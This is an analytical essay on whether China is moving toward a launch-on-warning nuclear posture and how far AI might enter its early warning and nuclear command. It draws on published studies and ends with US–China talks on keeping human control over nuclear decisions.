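Launching before an attack lands assumes that the missile in the silo already has a warhead on it. China calls its peacetime alert level "moderate", which in practice seems to mean that readiness varies between units. In 2024 the Pentagon described some units at heightened readiness and others with their launchers, missiles and warheads kept apart. Brigades also carry out "combat readiness duty" and "high alert duty", in which a battalion stands ready to launch quickly. Kristensen and colleagues point out that these duties do not require nuclear warheads on the missiles, though outsiders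 cannot rule out that the missiles carry them.

In a crisis the force would move up a ladder of readiness. Kristensen and colleagues list six stages, drawing on earlier studies of the Chinese system:

1. Standing war preparedness is the everyday condition.
2. At Class 3 alert, missile bases speed up launch preparations and tighten security.
3. At Class 2, the bases and their air-defence and ground crews go to maximum readiness.
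4. At Class 1, designated base commanders gain the authority to launch, but only once a formal order arrives from the Central Military Commission.
5. A preparatory order gives precise timing. Mobile launchers move to their launch sites and silo crews begin their final steps.
6. The formal order authorizes the launch.

This sequence suits a war that builds up over days or weeks. Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear attack on China would most likely follow such a build-up, which would give crews time to fit the warheads. But a force that meant to launch on warning would already have to be at about the fourth stage when a satellite detected a missile plume, with little left to do except give the orders.

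Delivering and fitting the warheads is the slowest part of preparing a launch. Each missile base has a special unit that stores warheads and manages their transport, and road or rail convoys may carry them to the brigades. Even at the silo fields, where warheads may be stored nearby, moving each one to its silo and fitting it to the missile would almost certainly take longer than the attacking missile's flight. A silo can therefore take part in an early warning counterstrike only if its missile is already fitted with a warhead.

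Few outsiders claim to know how many of China's nuclear warheads are mated to missiles. Cheng cites a 2024 SIPRI estimate by Kristensen and Korda of about 24. In 2026 they and their colleagues were more cautious, writing that a small number of land-based missiles may have carried warheads during training exercises, but that this was uncertain.

Mating a warhead to its missile also changes who controls the weapon. While the warhead is in storage, a brigade commander cannot fire a nuclear missile even if he wants to. Once it is on the missile, Xi has to trust the brigade, its equipment and any locks the designers have built in. The purge gave him reasons to distrust the officers and the hardware, which is why Kristensen and colleagues doubt that he would hand warheads over in peacetime. Cheng argues that Xi also seems unlikely to delegate launch authority in advance, given his concentration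 of power and doubts about the PLA. Without delegation, launching before an attack lands depends on reaching the top leadership within minutes.

China could get around this by keeping the warheads near the silos, under the commission's control, and releasing them only in a serious crisis. Zhao suggested in 2015 that China could at least refrain from launching on warning in peacetime. But mounting hundreds of warheads on missiles during a crisis could look to Washington like preparation for a first strike. The United States keeps its own missiles ready at all times partly to avoid having to raise their alert level in a crisis.

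### The evidence for a shift

China's warning network has grown quickly. According to Gorgoń, the Pentagon credited China with at least one warning satellite in 2019 and at least three by 2022, then counted two more launches in 2024 and early 2025, for a likely total of five. These satellites and the radars that accompany them show that China wants to detect distant missile launches, but not how it would respond. Besides launching its missiles, China could use a few minutes' warning to move mobile ones out of their garrisons or into deep tunnels, and it would need the same sensors for a missile-defence system. The network also has little redundancy. Gorgoń warns that with only three satellites, the loss of one could blind it, which would make the satellites an obvious first target for an enemy planning a first strike.

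The rapid series of ICBM launches in December 2024 is more direct evidence of whether China could launch before an attack lands. The Department of Defense takes it as a sign that the PLA can launch multiple silo-based missiles quickly. An early warning counterstrike would require this ability, since missiles that had not yet launched could be destroyed. But the Pentagon has not said that a simulated warning set off the launches, or how long the crews had spent preparing. A force that had survived one wave of warheads and expected another would also want to launch quickly. Korda notes that there was very little public reporting on the event, so outsiders have almost nothing to check.

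In a November 2021 drill, exercise controllers told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the battalion commander ordered the troops to launch on the spot before the missile hit. Gorgoń describes a similar case in which a brigade fired and dispersed its equipment a minute before the imagined warheads arrived. Kristensen and colleagues say the 2021 exercise suggests that the Rocket Force practises launching on warning, but the Chinese report did not specify whether the battalion was nuclear or conventional. The commander's role also raises doubt, because in a nuclear unit the decision to launch would belong to the Central Military Commission, so either the order had already come or the drill was about something else. The exercise is good evidence that crews train to fire under time pressure, but only weakly indicates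 how the national leadership would handle a warning.

A fourth event came in September 2024, when China fired an unarmed ICBM about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test since 1980. The analyst Decker Eveleth, whom Cheng cites, suggested that the test might have simulated an early warning counterstrike. But the Department of Defense thinks the PLA was probably practising a launch meant to frighten an opponent during a war, as well as checking the missile at full range.

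Chinese military writing suggests that the Rocket Force is trying to react faster. After the Party congress of October 2022, the force's newspaper began to equate peacetime duty with combat, using slogans such as "duty is battle". Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force strategist, has claimed that units cut their reaction times "from days and hours to minutes". Researchers at the Rocket Force University of Engineering have published several papers on evaluating an early warning counterstrike system, and one group called it a "new form" of active defence. Cheng treats these papers as evidence of a shift but warns that military texts do not necessarily reflect the leaders' views.

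### An option or a standing policy?

In April 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that China was placing a number of ICBMs on a launch-on-warning posture, as Responsible Statecraft (2022) reported. The Pentagon's December 2025 report is more cautious, saying that China "probably made progress on its attempts to achieve" a launch-on-warning capability in 2024 and will probably keep refining it for the rest of the decade. It also judges that the loaded desert silos are "very likely intended to support" this capability.

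*Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) finds that China has all three elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture: sensors that can track an attack, forces that can launch at short notice, and a command system that can turn a warning into an order. However, it concludes that the PLA does not appear to have adopted this posture.

Kristensen and colleagues are more sceptical, saying the preparations could just as well mean that China wants to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, not necessarily to launch on warning. They also say that China has planned for decades to arm its DF-5s and mobile ICBMs in a crisis and fire them before an enemy could destroy them. That makes the recent evidence look less like a break with the past. It also means that riding out an attack was never quite as firm a rule as it is usually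 described.

*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) examined Chinese-language debates and found "limited evidence of a shift" in nuclear strategy, although China was changing its forces to secure its second strike. The study predates the 2024 launches and the Pentagon's report of more than 100 loaded silos, so it cannot settle what those developments mean. Tong Zhao, who in 2015 urged China to be very cautious about launch on warning, wrote in August 2025 that China "may be preparing to adopt" launch under attack (excerpted in Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Proliferation News*, 2025).

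The Pentagon and FAS can both be right, because the Pentagon is describing a capability in development and FAS is denying that anyone has proved a formal change of policy. In a long crisis, with warheads already on the missiles, China could probably launch some of its silo-based missiles before an attack landed. In a surprise peacetime attack it probably could not, unless it keeps far more warheads on its missiles than outside researchers believe. Evidence that the silos are routinely armed would do most to change that judgement, but commercial satellites are unlikely to provide it.

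### Would it break no first use?

China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. If it fired back while enemy missiles were still in the air, whether it broke that promise would depend on when a nuclear weapon counts as "used". China would keep the promise if launching a weapon counts as using it, but break it if only an explosion does.

*The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, allowed a rapid counterattack once China had confirmed that the enemy had launched nuclear missiles, and "before they have caused actual nuclear damage to us". It treated this as consistent with no first use. The 2020 edition dropped the passage but still called for forces to stay on high alert and launch quickly once ordered. Cheng reads this as a wish for readiness without a commitment to fire before the first explosion.

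China's diplomats have taken the opposite view. In 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that launch on warning would violate a no-first-use policy and called on all nuclear powers to give it up. Beijing has not reconciled the two positions. Its November 2025 white paper lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities it is improving, which the Arms Control Association says falls short of confirming the Pentagon's claim. China's April 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference promises a counterstrike "in the event that the country suffers a nuclear attack". Read literally, that means China would retaliate only after being hit, although the wording could arguably cover an attack whose missiles are still in flight.

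The textbook's argument works only if the warning is correct. China could not recall an ICBM launched after a false alarm, so it would have used nuclear weapons first by any definition. Zhao raises a harder case, in which the missiles are real but China cannot tell whether they carry nuclear warheads, or whether they are aimed at its nuclear forces or something nearby. This is a bigger problem with conventional strikes on bases where China keeps nuclear and conventional missiles together than with US ICBMs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, whose deployed warheads are nuclear. The 2013 textbook would require China to establish that incoming missiles were nuclear, but infrared satellites and radar cannot detect what a warhead contains.

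## How far might AI enter China's nuclear command?

If China tried to launch before an attack landed, its leaders would have a few minutes to judge the sensor data and give an order. Software could do some of this work faster than people. AI might take on four jobs, and the public evidence differs for each.

| Job | What the software would do | Public evidence in China |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an attack | Classify sensor data as a real missile or a false alarm | Research, no confirmed use |
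| Advising commanders | Summarize the situation, predict enemy moves, suggest responses | Contracts for other military uses, only discussion for nuclear command |
| Guiding missiles | Steer, find targets, evade defences | Research and reported testing |
| Authorizing a launch | Give the order without a person | Discussion only, mostly hostile to the idea |

The firmest evidence on AI advice to commanders comes from contracts. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found that the PLA's ground force had hired 4Paradigm, a company that sells a machine-learning platform for modelling and decision-making. In 2020 the Strategic Support Force, which then ran the missile-warning radars, reportedly ordered an AI "early warning" platform, but it was meant to detect cyber threats. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, lists decision-support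 systems among the areas where the PLA is stepping up its work, but none of this evidence shows AI advising anyone on nuclear use.

The evidence on missile guidance is easy to overstate. Saalman's summary lists the DF-26 and China's hypersonic glide vehicles among the systems with AI-enabled functions, but the detailed chapter mostly describes what AI could add, such as pattern recognition to help a DF-26 hit a moving ship. Guidance software also runs after the launch order, so a mistake could send a missile to the wrong place but could not start a nuclear war by itself.

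No public evidence shows that China lets software authorize a launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that China's "Chairman Responsibility System" gives launch authority solely to the chairman of the Central Military Commission. Automating the order would require Xi Jinping, the current chairman, to give up a power he seems unwilling to share even with his generals.

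### Two sensors or one verdict

AI is most likely to matter in recognizing an attack. The American rule of dual phenomenology requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, and China has the satellites and radars to follow it.

In April 2026 Richter and Tom argued in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that it probably does not. Both are students at the University of California, Berkeley, and they worked from Chinese military and technical writing. Their main evidence is research on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one judgement. Authors from PLA units linked to the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang designed a fusion system to make ballistic missile detection faster and more automatic. In 2017 and 2018, other PLA-affiliated authors used AI-assisted models to combine several sensors' measurements of a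 missile into a single output.

Sensor fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails and can speed up detection. But staff who receive only a combined assessment may be unable to tell which sensors detected the missile. Richter and Tom worry that operators short of time would trust a high-confidence assessment without checking whether the satellite and the radar had each detected an attack.

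Richter and Tom also think the PLA puts speed first. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* says very little about false alarms, and in November 2025 a text from China's National Defense University praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Chinese researchers do study false alarms, but mostly as an engineering problem. One group proposed combining several scans before declaring a detection, and others examined what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Richter and Tom found few proposals for political or procedural safeguards, apart from a ban on automated retaliation. They judge it unlikely that China has an automated retaliation system.

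Cruise missiles and stealth bombers are harder to confirm with two kinds of sensor, because their infrared signatures are weak and they do not follow predictable ballistic paths. Richter and Tom think China wants to detect them in order to shoot them down, not to trigger nuclear retaliation. If so, a false alarm would risk a nuclear launch mainly when it appeared to show incoming ballistic missiles.

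The study's weakness is that it infers practice from published papers. Engineers can publish algorithms, but launch procedures are secret, so outsiders would expect to find few papers about procedural safeguards whether or not China had them. A command centre could use fusion software and still show its staff separate satellite and radar reports. Richter and Tom accept that fusion does not rule out dual phenomenology, and say a high-confidence judgement is difficult. Korda drew the opposite conclusion from the same satellites and radars.

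Richter and Tom list three things that would change their assessment: evidence that fused results only advise the staff, separate algorithms for each type of sensor, and more discussion by China's leaders of false alarms. They found little of any. Their paper is good evidence that Chinese military researchers want sensor fusion, but much weaker evidence about what the commission requires before a launch.

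### What a shared fault does

Suppose two sensors each give a false alarm in one period out of 1,000, and their errors are independent. The chance that both give a false alarm in the same period is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A shared fault that triggers both in one period out of 10,000 would raise that chance to about 101 in a million, roughly 100 times as high.

If each period lasts an hour, the independent sensors would give a joint false alarm about once in 114 years. With the shared fault, they would give one about every 14 months. These numbers are invented, but they show why a second sensor helps only if it fails for different reasons. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault, so making either sensor more accurate would hardly reduce it.

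If one AI model processes both sensors' data, a software error or a gap in the training data could distort both readings at once. No country has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train on, so the gaps could be large. Chinese analysts cited by Yuan worry about insufficient and biased data, cyber manipulation, and the difficulty of understanding how an AI system reached its answer.

Two Cold War false alarms illustrate the difference. In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for a missile, as the Irregular Warfare Center recounts, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Radar would not have made the same mistake. In 1980 a faulty computer chip in the US warning network generated false reports of missiles, which officers dismissed after directly checking the sensors, which were working. A system that gave officers only a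 conclusion drawn from combined sensor data would make that check harder.

Requiring two sensors to agree, however, makes the system more likely to miss a real attack. If each sensor independently missed one attack in 20, a rule that needed both would miss nearly one in ten. That matters to a country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike. A survey of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2018, found that the main worry was false negatives, attacks the system fails to detect. According to Richter and Tom, US military analysts had different priorities. The survey predates most of China's warning satellites, so it is better evidence of the early Chinese debate than of the current one.

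### A filter or a trigger

Some Chinese authors expect AI to make nuclear war less likely. In a 2018 report for Tsinghua University, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng suggested that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when governments distrust each other. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgement. Other analysts cited by Richter and Tom think AI could separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide.

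Even if AI processed warning data instantly, it could remove only part of the few minutes that a satellite alert takes to reach a command centre, and radar still could not detect a missile until it came within range. AI might save more time in briefing leaders and preparing orders, but it would then be shaping their choice as well as filtering the data.

Other authors stress the dangers. In July 2021 PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, published an article by Xu Lin and two co-authors that called AI a key variable for global strategic stability. It cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated nuclear retaliation. Lu Chuanying, an expert on cyberspace governance, has written that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could make people doubt the system's decisions in an emergency. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, argued in 2024 that false alarms would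 be more likely if all the major powers raised their nuclear readiness. Richter and Tom read this as indirect criticism of China's own early warning counterstrike posture.

These views are compatible, and sometimes the same person holds both. Yuan cites Zhang's 2022 article for the risks of military AI, while Saalman cites it for the benefits. A Chinese planner could want AI to filter alarms and still oppose letting it launch anything. Rejecting automated retaliation does not settle the harder case, in which a human has two minutes to accept or reject an AI system's assessment and no independent way to check it.

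### Fear of American AI

Much of the Chinese worry is about US AI. Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies in November 2026, and *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the results. Military researchers fear that AI will help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, leaving too few to retaliate. The American lead in advanced chips adds to the concern. Yuan found similar fears in Chinese academic writing, along with a worry that AI would improve US defences against any missiles that survived a strike.

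Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science forecast that AI could cut US nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes "to 90 seconds or less". In May 2026 the US government again promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. AI Frontiers argues that armed forces are adopting AI rapidly, but not for nuclear decisions.

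The forecast has some basis. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now integral to the command's data analysis (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Faster analysis could shorten the staff work before a president decides, but China would have as long as before to react to a launch because the missiles' flight time would not change. The greater danger to China is that US forces could find a mobile launcher and hit it before it moved.

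This fear could push China towards automation. Chen and Zhu argued in 2018 that AI could cause instability by weakening confidence in a country's ability to retaliate, even without destroying that ability. Leaders might then feel pressure to strike first, and an arms race could lead countries to deploy unsafe AI. But China has other possible responses that do not require software to control the launch order. Chen and Zhu suggested attacking or deceiving the enemy's sensors, or strengthening silos, and Stanciuc reports that China is also testing AI to help its missiles evade defences.

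Automating the launch order would be most tempting if a submarine fired from nearby, because Xi might have almost no time to decide. If China were determined to launch its silo missiles even then, it would have to delegate the decision in advance to an officer or a machine. It could instead ride out the attack, as it has traditionally planned to do. Fear of US AI is therefore a stronger reason for China to use AI for detection, concealment and missile guidance than for authorizing a launch.

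It also gives Beijing a reason to negotiate. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than traditional arms control or broader agreements on AI. The institute adds that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay useful for years.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two countries' first official talks on AI, six months earlier, had ended without a joint statement.

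The Lima statement does not clearly restrict AI in early warning, where a system could inform Xi's decision on nuclear use by alerting him to an attack. Two months earlier, a summit on military AI in South Korea produced a broader text, which called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. China may not have been objecting to this wording, since it has generally stayed away from that Western-led process.

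China's later statements have been less specific. Its November 2025 white paper says that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control, without naming nuclear weapons. A defence ministry spokesperson used similar language in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The wording may be broader only because the white paper was discussing military AI in general.

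Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks contained this agreement. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

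Bessent's version would cover far more decisions than the Lima statement, but it rests on one official's account, and "involved" could describe someone who merely approves a machine's recommendation. The Lima statement is still the clearest commitment the two presidents have made together on nuclear weapons and AI.

### What an outsider could check

"Human control" could describe very different arrangements. In one, Xi receives separate reports from satellites and radars and then decides. In another, he receives a single AI assessment and has two minutes to approve a launch. Both keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a launch requires a person's authorization. In a third, a launch would proceed automatically unless someone stopped it, which puts the human only "on the loop". The Lima statement appears to allow the second arrangement and probably excludes the third, but the two governments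 have not agreed on definitions.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have worked on AI terminology since 2019 through an unofficial dialogue between US and Chinese experts. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that each team published its own glossary so that each side could understand what the other meant. Comparing the glossaries can expose a disagreement before diplomats hide it in a joint statement, but it cannot show whether either military follows its own definitions.

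In September 2026 experts in a US–China dialogue, probably the same one, proposed more concrete measures: red lines around nuclear systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*). AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their concern that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving a government minutes to decide whether it was under attack.

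The hotline is the easiest of these to check, because both governments can test whether someone answers. That same month, Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. A red line around nuclear systems is harder to verify, because a country that found an intruder in its network might not know who had sent it or whether a person had ordered the attack.

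Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants to keep AI warning software physically disconnected from launch authority. This would be easier to verify than a promise of human control, because inspectors could in principle trace cables and examine equipment. But the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, according to the association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other inspect its systems. Even if the software were disconnected, an officer could read a false AI warning and pass it by telephone to a leader, who might then order a launch.

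Kimball would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, but outsiders could hardly check this because the planning happens on secret computers. The association's other ideas include regular reports to an international expert body and the independent audits that Kimball (2026) proposes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Audits would be the better test, but Beijing's secrecy makes reports more realistic. The reports would be more useful if they answered narrow questions, such as whether warning staff see separate satellite and radar assessments and what they must do when the two disagree. Beijing could still answer falsely, but intelligence agencies would have a specific claim to compare with exercises and intercepted communications.

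Kimball also urges nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. For China, that could mean continuing to keep warheads off most of its silo missiles. China could not then launch those missiles within minutes of a false alarm, whether people or software had misread the sensors. Outsiders would have trouble verifying this too, and China would give up the ability to fire those missiles before an attack landed.
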